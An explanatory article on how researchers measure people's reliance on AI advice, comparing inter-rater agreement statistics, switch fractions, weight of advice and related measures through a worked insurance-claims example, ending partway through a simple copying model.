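# Agreement between people as a sign of reliance on AI advice

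## What it means to agree and what it means to rely

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same cases, called raters, give the same answers. Researchers in medicine, law and text labelling use it to check whether a judgement depends on the case or on who makes it. Many raters now work with an AI system that offers an answer for each case. When they all see the same AI answer, their own answers may move closer together. This convergence is easy to measure, but whether it shows how far the raters rely on the AI depends on what "agree" and "rely" mean.

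Suppose five reviewers at an insurance company read the same hundred claims and decide whether to pay each one or refer it to the fraud team. They first work alone. Then the company shows all five the same AI recommendation for each claim and lets them answer again. The reviewers agree with one another more often in the second round. This could mean that they are following the AI, that they have become more accurate, or just that they benefited from a second look at difficult files.

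### Three comparisons

Comparing a reviewer's answer with a colleague's measures inter-rater agreement, which doesn't take the AI's recommendation into account. Comparing it with the recommendation measures agreement with the AI, and comparing it with the correct answer measures accuracy. People often treat these measures as the same, and in practice they often rise together, but they don't have to.

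The table shows two of the hundred claims. Both were fraudulent, so the right answer was to refer them. The AI mistakenly recommended paying file 1, but it recommended referring file 2.

| | File 1, alone | File 1, with AI | File 2, alone | File 2, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | refer | refer | pay | pay |
| Rater B | refer | pay | pay | pay |
| Rater C | refer | pay | pay | pay |
| Rater D | pay | pay | pay | refer |
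| Rater E | pay | pay | pay | refer |
| Pairs of raters who agree (of 10) | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Raters who match the AI (of 5) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Raters who are right (of 5) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

On file 1, the raters come to agree more with one another and with the AI, but they become less accurate. On file 2, they all start with the same wrong answer. Two of them then adopt the AI's recommendation, so agreement with the AI and accuracy both rise while inter-rater agreement drops sharply. Across both files, the number of agreeing pairs falls from 14 to 10, matches with the AI rise from two to six, and the number of right answers stays at three.

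In File 1, rater D might instead have found the recommendation so badly reasoned that D switched to "refer". If nobody else had changed their answer, four raters would have answered "refer" and one "pay". That makes six agreeing pairs, the same number as in the table, even though the group has moved away from the AI. Raters who all match the AI must match one another, but a group can also agree in rejecting the recommendation.

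A study can measure these quantities separately if it is designed to. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) asked 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. During the review, some people saw a statistical model's price prediction beside each apartment. The researchers separately recorded how much each person revised an estimate, how far the estimate was from the real listing price, and how far it was from the average of all respondents.

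Apartments have listing prices, but in many other fields the "correct answer" is itself a product of agreement between people. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. The researchers counted a finding as present when at least half of a separate group of 10 to 13 radiologists, who had read the same images independently, reported it. The radiologists in this separate group agreed only weakly with one another, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen images on which readers differed. Accuracy in such a study means agreement with an earlier group of raters who worked without the AI. That standard is reasonable and probably the best available, but it depends more on agreement between raters than the word "accuracy" suggests.

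### Reliance as a change of answer

Reliance differs in kind from all of these because it concerns a change. It is how far the recommendation moves a rater's answer towards the AI's and away from the rater's unaided judgement, which is the answer the rater gave, or would have given, without seeing the recommendation.

Reliance is also distinct from trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Someone can have either without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is best.

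On file 1, four of the five raters matched the AI, but D and E would have paid the claim anyway. B and C changed their answers. On file 2, two raters matched the AI, and both had changed their answers. So the recommendation changed two raters' answers on each file, even though twice as many raters matched the AI on file 1.

Some studies nevertheless measure reliance by agreement alone. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an experiment on second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, defines "overall reliance" as the chance that a person's decision matches the model's prediction. By that definition, D and E rely on the AI just as much as B and C do. Five competent people who had never seen the AI's output would also score high, as long as the AI was competent too. The score therefore combines the AI's influence with agreement that would have occurred anyway. It can still be useful for comparing groups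 that see the same cases under different conditions, since the agreement that would have occurred anyway should be about the same in each group.

Schemmer and colleagues ask people for an initial answer before showing them the AI's advice. The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four in which the advice merely confirms the initial answer. If the final answer is also the same, it is impossible to observe whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If the final answer is different, it is doubtful whether "reliance" is the right word for what happened. Schemmer and colleagues also give an ethical reason for collecting the initial answer: it matters whether the AI's advice led someone into a mistake or whether that person would have made it alone.

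*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same restriction when it formally defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own. For the insurer, this level is two out of three on file 1 and two out of five on file 2.

Restricting reliance to changes of answer can miss some effects of AI advice. A recommendation that repeats a rater's own answer may still affect the rater, for instance by leading them to stop looking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less.

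People revise their judgements when they get a second look, with or without advice, so not every change of answer is a sign of reliance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues therefore included a group that reviewed its estimates without help. Without such a group, a researcher who counts switches will credit the AI with some changes that would have happened anyway.

### Answering before or after the advice

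To observe a change, a researcher has to know the rater's initial answer. Most experiments record it with a sequential procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the stages. The participant makes a prediction and rates their confidence in it, reads the AI's prediction and an explanation, then predicts again and gives a new confidence rating. In the concurrent procedure, the participant sees the case and the recommendation together and answers once. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty used the sequential procedure and four used the concurrent one, with some using both.

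The concurrent procedure is closer to much real work. *Does More Advice Help?* uses it because people doing AI-assisted labelling commonly see the model's recommendation upfront and never record a view of their own. But it leaves no record of unaided judgement. If the insurer had displayed its recommendations from the start, the table would lose both columns headed "alone". File 1 would show four payments and one referral, with nothing to distinguish B and C, who changed their minds, from D and E, who did not. A comparison group working without the AI could show roughly how many raters would have paid the claim unaided, but not which ones.

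Asking for an initial answer also affects what people answer later, because of anchoring, the pull of a value seen beforehand on a later judgement. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, listed adjustment from an anchor among three rules of thumb people use when unsure. In one demonstration, retold in Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment*, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 45% among those who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10.

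Unlike the wheel, which carried no information about Africa, an AI recommendation usually carries information about the case, so a rater who moves towards it may be anchored or may be learning something. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two by how much weight the person gives the AI's output. In its model, a rational person combines prior beliefs, the evidence and the AI's output, while an anchored person gives the AI's output too much weight and the rest too little. The experiment tested whether extra time weakens anchoring, using the rate of agreement with the AI as the measure. Agreement fell when people had longer to think, which is consistent with weaker anchoring. But extra time may also improve people's unaided judgement, which would lower agreement on cases where the AI is wrong even if anchoring did not change.

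Fogliato and colleagues compared the two procedures directly. Some of their radiologists saw the AI's output alongside the X-ray, while others had to record provisional findings before they could reveal it. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised a provisional finding when the AI contradicted it. Fogliato and colleagues discuss two explanations, and both may well be correct. The AI's output may have anchored the radiologists who saw it at once, and those who answered first may have been anchored by their own answer and reluctant to go back on it. Either way, the sequential procedure clearly records when answers change, but it may understate how much they change in a workplace where the advice is on screen from the start.

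The gap between the procedures does not always appear. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people who saw the AI's advice first followed wrong recommendations more often than people who saw it afterwards, but only when they were short of time. Time pressure also increased the advice's influence in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a sequential study of pathology experts. The experts averaged 0.51 on a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's.

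### Two readings of convergence

Suppose the insurer has established that the recommendation caused its reviewers to converge. Whether that is good depends on how valuable their original differences were.

Kahneman and his co-authors see such differences mostly as a defect. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony, Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, he points out, at least one is wrong. Kahneman adds that judges should be interchangeable and give the same sentence in the same case. He distinguishes noise, the scatter in judgements, from bias, the average error that shifts them in one direction. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *When noise influences decision making*, object to noise on grounds of fairness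 as well as quality.

Disagreement between employees can lose a firm business. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, in *Noise*, describe a customer who accidentally sent one application to two offices of the same financial firm, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor. An organisation can measure such disagreement with a noise audit, in which many employees judge the same case separately. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports an audit at an insurance company where the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgement, the median answer was 10%.

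On this reading, a shared recommendation is a remedy, and convergence is a sign that it is working. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trace the idea to Kahneman, whose most radical proposal is to replace human judges with algorithms. A milder one is to have algorithms advise the judges. Sibony accepts that an algorithm may introduce a systematic bias of its own, which he calls a very serious issue, but he would make sure that algorithms are unbiased rather than give them up.

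The other reading starts from the reasons for asking five people instead of one, which are partly statistical. Tversky and Kahneman observed in their 1974 article that, for sources of a given quality, a prediction can be more accurate when the sources are independent than when they largely repeat one another. Yet people feel more confident when the sources repeat one another. Five reviewers who all relied on the same recommendation are to that extent repeating it, so their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is.

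Variation between people can also be valuable for a reason other than cancelling errors. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues aim to make people more consistent, but they allow that variation is "indispensable" in some settings because it reflects differences in background knowledge, moral and political stance or life experience. If all the members of a panel give the same answer about whether a message is offensive, the panel may have lost the information it was assembled to provide.

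The two readings have more in common than this suggests. Kahneman and Sibony also want people to judge independently and combine their answers only afterwards. Sibony describes a meeting about next year's inflation in which the boss speaks first and everyone else gradually moves to the boss's figure. He uses it to show how companies hide their noise from themselves without necessarily judging any better. An AI recommendation that appears on every screen before anyone has answered plays much the same role as the boss. A noise audit of the insurer's file 1 with the recommendation on screen would show an improvement, from four agreeing pairs to six, but the one reviewer who disagreed with the others, A, would be the only one with the right answer. In Kahneman's terms, noise fell and bias grew, but an audit that compares people only with one another would detect the fall in noise and miss the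 growth in bias.

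## How agreement and reliance are measured

To audit its reviewers, the insurer needs to measure how closely they agree. Statisticians have several measures of agreement, and one can fall while another stays the same after the same advice. Measures of reliance instead compare each rater's initial answer with their final one, which requires more data.

### Agreement on categories

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. For a larger group, it is the share of pairs that agree. On the insurer's two files, it fell from 70% to 50% when the reviewers saw the AI's advice. Percent agreement is easy to understand, but it is high whenever one answer is much more common than the others. Two reviewers who each paid 90% of claims at random would still agree on 82% of them.

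Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer. If two reviewers each pay half of all claims and refer the other half, by chance they would both pay a quarter of the claims and both refer another quarter, so they would agree on 50% of claims. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

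This correction complicates studies of AI advice. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same hundred claims alone, and each decides to pay 50 of them. The AI then recommends paying nearly all of them, and each reviewer now pays 90.

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 41 | 81 |
| Both refer | 41 | 1 |
| One pays, the other refers | 18 | 18 |
| Percent agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
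| Kappa | 0.64 | 0 |

The reviewers disagree on 18 claims in both rounds, so percent agreement is unchanged, but kappa drops from 0.64 to 0 after each reviewer changes at least 40 answers from "refer" to "pay". Kappa fell because it reflects whether the reviewers pick out the same claims, and in the second round they referred 19 claims between them but only one in common. Kappa is misleading as a sign of reliance here, because it fell to 0 just as both reviewers started following the AI. Advice that made a rare answer more common could raise kappa even if the reviewers disagreed as often as before.

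Kappa also depends on how often each rater pays claims. Suppose one reviewer pays 30 of 100 claims and another pays 60. If they agree on 60 claims, kappa is 0.26. If the first reviewer then sees the AI's advice and pays 70, while the second still pays 60 and they still agree on 60 claims, kappa falls to 0.13. This is because their overall rates are now closer and chance agreement has risen from 46% to 54%.

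Kappas are also hard to compare across tasks. Raters who are right 85% of the time reach a kappa of about 0.49 when there are two equally common categories and 0.69 when there are ten. Many researchers call values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", following a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, but Landis and Koch based the scale on personal opinion.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters. Fleiss's kappa handles larger groups, and different people may judge different cases. Observed agreement is the average share of agreeing pairs per case. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's overall share. The insurer's five reviewers gave seven "pay" answers and three "refer" answers across the two files, both alone and with the AI, so chance agreement was 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 each time. Fleiss's kappa fell from 0.29 alone to −0.19 with the AI.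 The calculation is the same for more files, but two are far too few for a reliable estimate.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and the researcher can choose how much each disagreement counts. If reviewers score claims for risk from 1 to 10, a 4 against a 5 can count as a small disagreement and a 1 against a 9 as a large one. The value depends on that choice, so a paper has to report it. With plain categories and many cases, alpha is very close to Fleiss's kappa and has the same weakness. For the two reviewers in the table, it would drop from about 0.64 to about 0.

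### Agreement on numbers

When raters give numbers, such as a payout in dollars, exact matches are rare, and researchers often turn to the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form it is:

intraclass correlation = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance within cases)

The variance between cases reflects how much the claims differ from one another, and the variance within cases reflects how much the reviewers differ about the same claim. A value near 1 means that almost all the variation in answers comes from differences between the claims. Researchers can use this value to decide whether one reviewer's figures are good enough to rank claims.

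The correlation can change even if the reviewers disagree exactly as much as before. If the variance between claims and the variance between reviewers on the same claim are both 1, the correlation is 0.50. If the variance between claims triples and the other stays the same, the correlation rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. This could happen because the AI's estimates separate cheap claims from expensive ones more sharply than the reviewers did, or because someone picked a more varied set of claims for the AI round.

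The correlation can also fall when reviewers agree more closely. If the AI's estimates all lie close to the average claim, they may bring the reviewers closer together on each claim, but they also make the claims look more alike. If the variance within cases halves from 1 to 0.5 while the variance between cases drops from 4 to 1, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

The intraclass correlation also has several versions. Some count a constant difference between reviewers as disagreement, such as when one is always a thousand dollars above another, and others ignore it. If the main effect of the AI is to bring a habitually generous reviewer's amounts closer to everyone else's, a version that ignores constant differences will not show that effect.

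A more direct measure is the spread of answers within each case, usually their standard deviation, averaged over all cases. Suppose five reviewers value a claim at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 thousand dollars, a standard deviation of about 3,160 dollars. After seeing an AI estimate of 10 thousand dollars, they answer 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 thousand, and the standard deviation halves to about 1,580 dollars. Differences between claims do not affect this measure, and a manager can understand the result.

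The spread depends on the size of the claims, since reviewers will differ by more dollars over a burnt-down factory than over a stolen bicycle. Percentage differences, like those in the insurance audit described earlier, correct for this. A small spread can also be a bad sign, since reviewers who valued every claim at $8,000 would have no spread but would be useless. It is safest to report the variance within cases and the variance between cases separately, so that readers can see which one changed.

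### Switching to the AI's answer

Unlike the measures so far, the agreement fraction uses the AI's recommendation. It is the number of final answers that match the AI's divided by the number of cases. As file 1 showed, it also counts matching answers that people would have given without the AI. In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues say that this and other popular "reliance" measures actually measure agreement.

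The switch fraction takes the initial answer into account:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the initial answer differed from the AI's

Guo and colleagues define this as the level of reliance, which is two out of three on file 1 and two out of five on file 2. Campagner and colleagues, however, treat "switch fraction" as another name for a measure that divides by all the recommendations given, including those that matched the initial answer. By that definition, both files score two out of five. Switch fractions from different papers are therefore comparable only if their denominators are defined the same way.

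Raees and Papangelis found that eight of their 22 experiments used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction, often together. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions.

The switch fraction leaves out cases where the initial answer already matches the AI's, because they can't show whether the person would switch. For example, Reviewer D pays file 1 whether D follows every recommendation or ignores them all. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) also excludes such cases.

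Counting only the cases where a rater could switch to the AI's answer can remove most of the data. Suppose a rater and an AI are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%, which leaves 32% where they disagree and a switch is possible. These cases tend to be hard for the rater, the AI or both, so they are not a random sample, and the switch fraction describes only what people do when they disagree with the AI. Two raters of different skill will also disagree with the AI on different cases.

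Campagner and colleagues ask raters how confident they are before and after the advice, to look for its effect in cases where the rater's answer matches the AI's. They count the effect as good if both are right and the rater becomes more confident, or if both are wrong and the rater becomes less confident. This may pick up an influence that doesn't show in the answers, although a second look at a case can also make people more confident.

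The initial answer may not show a person's unaided judgement, because AI advice on earlier cases may already have affected it. In von Felten and colleagues' study, 46 participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They used one AI model trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed this possible effect and included the order of the cases in their analysis to track it. Someone who has picked up a model's pattern of diagnoses will often agree with it before seeing its advice. This results in fewer disagreements and fewer switches, even though the AI has had more influence.

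### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, the counterpart of the switch fraction is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

A weight of 0 means the rater ignored the advice, and 1 means the rater adopted it completely. The reviewer who went from 4 to 7 thousand dollars after seeing an estimate of 10 thousand moved 3 of the 6 thousand dollars between the first estimate and the AI's, so the weight is 0.5. The reviewers who started at 6, 8 and 12 thousand also score 0.5. For the one who started at 10 thousand, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is the same problem as before, since a rater who already agrees with the AI can't move any closer to its estimate.

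The measure is older than most research on AI advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers adopted the judge-advisor framework from studies of advice between people, and how AI studies surged around 2020.

The weight of advice can take extreme values when the initial answer is close to the advice. A reviewer who starts at 9,900 dollars, sees an estimate of 10,000 and ends at 10,500 scores 6. Researchers often drop such cases or clip the values to the range from 0 to 1. Some papers, including one by Campagner and colleagues, print the formula with absolute values, which hides whether the reviewer moved toward the advice or away from it. With an estimate of 10,000 dollars, a reviewer who goes from 8,000 down to 7,000 then scores 0.5, the same as one who goes up to 9,000.

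Average weights can also hide differences between raters. An average near 0.5, like the one for the pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*, could mean that every rater moved halfway toward the advice, or that half adopted it and half ignored it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of advice from language models, avoids averages by counting any positive weight as reliance, but a rater who moves 1% of the way toward the advice then counts as much as one who adopts it fully.

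### Good switches and bad switches

Two reviewers can have the same switch fraction even if one follows only good advice and the other only bad. Schemmer and colleagues therefore split it into two ratios, which need a correct answer for every case:

relative AI reliance = wrong initial answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong initial answer and correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct initial answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all cases with a correct initial answer and wrong advice

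On file 2, the AI was right and all five reviewers were initially wrong. Two of them switched, so relative AI reliance was 0.40. On file 1, the AI was wrong and three reviewers were initially right. Of these, only A kept their initial answer, so relative self-reliance was 0.33. The reviewers therefore accepted correct advice 40% of the time and wrong advice 67% of the time. The switch fraction across both files, four out of eight, doesn't show this difference.

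*To Rely or Not to Rely?* combines the two by dividing the acceptance rate for correct advice by the acceptance rate for wrong advice. The insurer's reviewers would score 0.6. A score above 1 would mean that they followed correct advice more readily than wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also reports accuracy on only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In a task with two possible answers, either the person or the AI must be right whenever they disagree, so this accuracy shows how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's. In that study, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than the others did.

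Under a rougher count that remains common, over-reliance means any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice. By that rule, four of the five reviewers over-relied on the AI for file 1, including D and E, who were wrong before they saw the recommendation. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) reject this count in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. They recorded initial answers in an experiment with 274 people who saw different styles of explanation. Explanations that included examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them also relied more on wrong advice.

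The relative measures use even fewer cases than the switch fraction. If a rater and an AI are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are again unrelated, each ratio uses only 16% of the cases, or about 19 out of 120. Campagner and colleagues point out that the confidence intervals are usually wider as a result.

### Without an initial answer

In the concurrent procedure, a control group can stand in for the missing initial answers. Researchers randomly assign similar raters to judge the same cases with or without the AI, then check how often each group's answers match the recommendation. If raters who would have matched the AI anyway still do so, and the others switch at some rate, then:

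switching rate = (agreement with the AI when raters see it − agreement when they don't) ÷ (1 − agreement when they don't)

Suppose that on file 1, 40% of a control group would pay, and 80% of the group with the AI pay. The switching rate is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 67%, which matches the switch fraction from the initial answers. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its baseline is unaided agreement instead of chance agreement. This baseline is better for studying reliance because skilled people agree with a good AI far more often than they would by chance. The switching rate is only an average, though, and raters who move away from the AI cancel out some of those who move towards it.

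Cognitive scientists have used a statistical model to estimate switching for individual raters. Their method requires each person to judge some cases with the AI and others without it. In their experiment, 60 people sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories, such as cats, boats and bicycles, in alternating runs of 48 pictures with advice and 16 without. The answers without advice went into an item-response model, a type of model that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question:

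log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

θ is the probability that a given person labels a given picture correctly without help. It depends on the person's ability (a), the picture's difficulty (d) and how sharply the picture separates more able people from less able ones (s). Even if someone saw a picture only with advice, the researchers could estimate how that person would have done alone, because they knew how the person did without help on other pictures and how other people did on this one.

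They then worked backwards from the answers given with advice. When the AI is right, a person can reach the correct answer alone or by switching, so the probability of a correct answer is θ + (1 − θ)α, where θ is the probability of being right alone and α is the probability of switching when the two disagree. If θ is 0.6 and the person is right 80% of the time with the AI's help, α must be 0.5. Wrong advice gives clearer evidence of switching. If a person's mistakes are spread evenly over the other 15 categories, someone who is right 60% of the time working alone will choose the AI's wrong label less than 3% of the time, so nearly every match suggests a switch.

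To check the estimates, the researchers had another 75 people do the task with the sequential procedure, which records switches directly. The rates differed, but people again switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate.

The method has weak points. Mistakes are rarely spread evenly across the wrong answers. People are more likely to mistake a blurred cat for a dog than for a boat, and the AI may be too. The model would count some of these shared errors as switches. It also assumes that nobody abandons an answer that the AI confirms. The two procedures may not always produce such similar behaviour, since radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study agreed with the AI less often when they answered before seeing its advice.

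### How much poor reliance costs

Even an exact switch fraction does not show whether people switch too often. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's initial answer and the AI's recommendation. This decision-maker always chooses the answer with the better expected result, and its score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always keeping the initial answer, whichever is better. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case.

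Suppose a reviewer and the AI disagree on ten claims, and the AI is right on six of them. Following the AI every time gives six right answers, and the ideal decision-maker gets all ten. (With hindsight, that is. A real decision-maker could only judge which answer was more likely to be right.)

Suppose two real reviewers each get eight right, two fewer than the ideal. The first follows the AI on six claims, the ideal number, but the AI is wrong on one of them. The second follows the AI on only four claims, all well chosen, and misses two more where it was right. Guo and colleagues would attribute the first reviewer's shortfall to "discrimination loss", because this reviewer followed the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker but not always on the right claims. They would attribute the second's to "reliance loss", because this reviewer chose as well as possible but didn't follow the AI often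 enough. To separate the two losses in general, they calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret earlier experiments. In one that used questions from a law school admission test, the original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If so, changing people's general level of trust in the AI would help less than showing them when it is likely to fail. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost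 nothing from their judgement.

Campagner and colleagues object that this approach covers only the acceptance of correct advice, not the rejection of wrong advice. That seems a fair criticism of the level of reliance alone, but accepting wrong advice does add to the discrimination loss. A more serious limitation, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge, is that they treat every decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's. People who give numerical estimates often settle on a number between the two.

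### High agreement with little influence

Campagner and colleagues show how much agreement and influence can differ. They analysed four diagnostic tasks in which clinicians recorded an answer, saw an AI's advice and answered again. Three of the tasks used a simulated AI whose accuracy was set in advance.

Their "influence index" is the change in chance-corrected agreement between clinician and AI from before the advice to after it. It measures how far clinicians move towards the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is right. To measure the effect on decision quality, they divide the odds of a correct answer with the AI by the odds without it. A value above 1 means that decisions improved.

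| Task | Clinicians | Agreement with the AI | Answers changed to match the AI | Influence index | Odds ratio for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 | 1.21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 | 1.06 |

Agreement with the AI was highest for endoscopy, but the advice changed more answers and improved decisions more on the heart traces and the X-rays. Agreement was almost the same on the X-ray and MRI tasks, yet the orthopaedists reading X-rays changed nearly a fifth of their answers to match the AI, while the radiologists reading MRI scans changed 3%.

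The MRI radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the simulated AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, their answers to a yes-or-no question would match in about 67% of cases even if the radiologists never saw the AI's advice. Most of the 71% agreement can therefore be explained without influence. When the radiologists started out wrong, they were also far more likely to reject correct advice than to accept it. Clinicians reading the heart traces, by contrast, were right only 56% of the time alone and about 67% of the time with the AI, as estimated from the odds ratio.

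The X-ray figures are rough because they come from seven orthopaedists and 12 images, or 84 pairs of answers. The zero for MRI also looks doubtful, because when Campagner and colleagues break the results down by type of radiologist and type of advice, every group has a small positive index, between 0.03 and 0.18. The index corrects for chance, so, like kappa, it is sensitive to how often each answer is given. But the contrast between the X-ray and MRI tasks is just as clear in the share of answers that changed.

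### Choosing a measure

When people's initial answers are available, individual measures capture reliance more directly. They show who changed their answer, in which direction and, if the correct answers are known, whether the change was an improvement. An agreement statistic for the group gives only indirect evidence of these changes.

Group measures are still useful when the individual record is missing. For example, an insurer might have old files that two reviewers judged separately, some from before it introduced an AI and some from after, but no record of the reviewers' initial answers and perhaps none of the AI's recommendations. A change in agreement between the reviewers would be one of the few available signs that the AI had an effect, although a researcher would have to rule out other causes. Group measures are also the right choice when the question is about the group itself,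 such as whether a second reviewer's opinion still adds anything to the first. The next section calculates how far a shared recommendation should move these measures.

| Measure | What it needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two or more raters per case | How often raters give the same answer | High whenever one answer dominates |
| Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa | The same, with answers in categories | Agreement beyond chance | Changes when answer frequencies change |
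| Krippendorff's alpha | The same, with any type of answer; some may be missing | Agreement beyond chance, with larger disagreements counting more | Changes with answer frequencies and with how disagreements are weighted |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical answers from two or more raters per case | How much of the variation comes from the cases | Changes when the cases become more or less varied |
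| Spread within a case | Numerical answers from two or more raters per case | How far apart raters are, in the original units | Large cases can dominate |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers and the AI's recommendations | How often raters match the AI | Includes matches that would have occurred anyway |
| Agreement fraction with a control group | The same, plus similar raters without the AI | The average rate of switching | Does not identify who switched |
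| Item-response model | Answers from each person with and without the AI, and correct answers | An estimate of each person's switching | Depends on assumptions about people's errors |
| Switch fraction | Initial answers, recommendations and final answers | How often raters give up their own answer for the AI's | Does not separate good switches from bad ones |
| Weight of advice | The same, with numerical answers | How far raters move towards the AI | Undefined or unstable when the initial answer is at or near the advice |
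| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | The same as for the switch fraction, plus correct answers | Whether raters follow correct advice and resist wrong advice | Uses few of the cases |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | The same, plus a way to score each decision | Whether raters follow the AI too often or too rarely, or on the wrong cases | Does not suit answers that fall between the rater's and the AI's |

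## The mathematics of a shared recommendation

In a simple model of copying, reviewers who follow the AI more often may agree with one another more, as one would expect, but their agreement can also stay level or fall. Which of these happens depends on how well their unaided answers match one another's and the AI's.

The model comes from the study of juries and committees. According to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote in a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more often than not and votes independently. Real voters influence one another, so *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) added an opinion leader. Each voter sides with the leader with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) developed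 the mathematics of majorities whose members depend on one another. The leader in these models influences votes but does not vote, much like an AI recommendation shown to every reviewer.

### Copying when unaided answers are unrelated

Suppose the insurer's reviewers either pay or refer each claim. On any claim, each reviewer copies the AI with probability r and otherwise gives an unaided answer. The model also assumes that:

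- reviewers decide separately whether to copy, and the decision has nothing to do with the claim;
- the AI and all the reviewers refer the same share of claims;
- unaided answers are unrelated to one another and to the AI's.

The last assumption is unrealistic, since competent people agree to some extent without help, but it makes the effect of copying easy to see.

The correlation between two sets of answers is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. When both sides refer the same share of claims, it is the same number as Cohen's kappa. A reviewer matches the AI perfectly on the share r of claims where the reviewer copies, and is unrelated to it on the rest. Answer frequencies are the same in both parts, so the overall correlation is just the weighted average:

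correlation with the AI = r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r

Two reviewers match perfectly only where both copy, which happens on r × r of the claims. On all the others, at least one of them gives an unaided answer, which is unrelated to whatever the other one answers. So:

correlation between raters = r²

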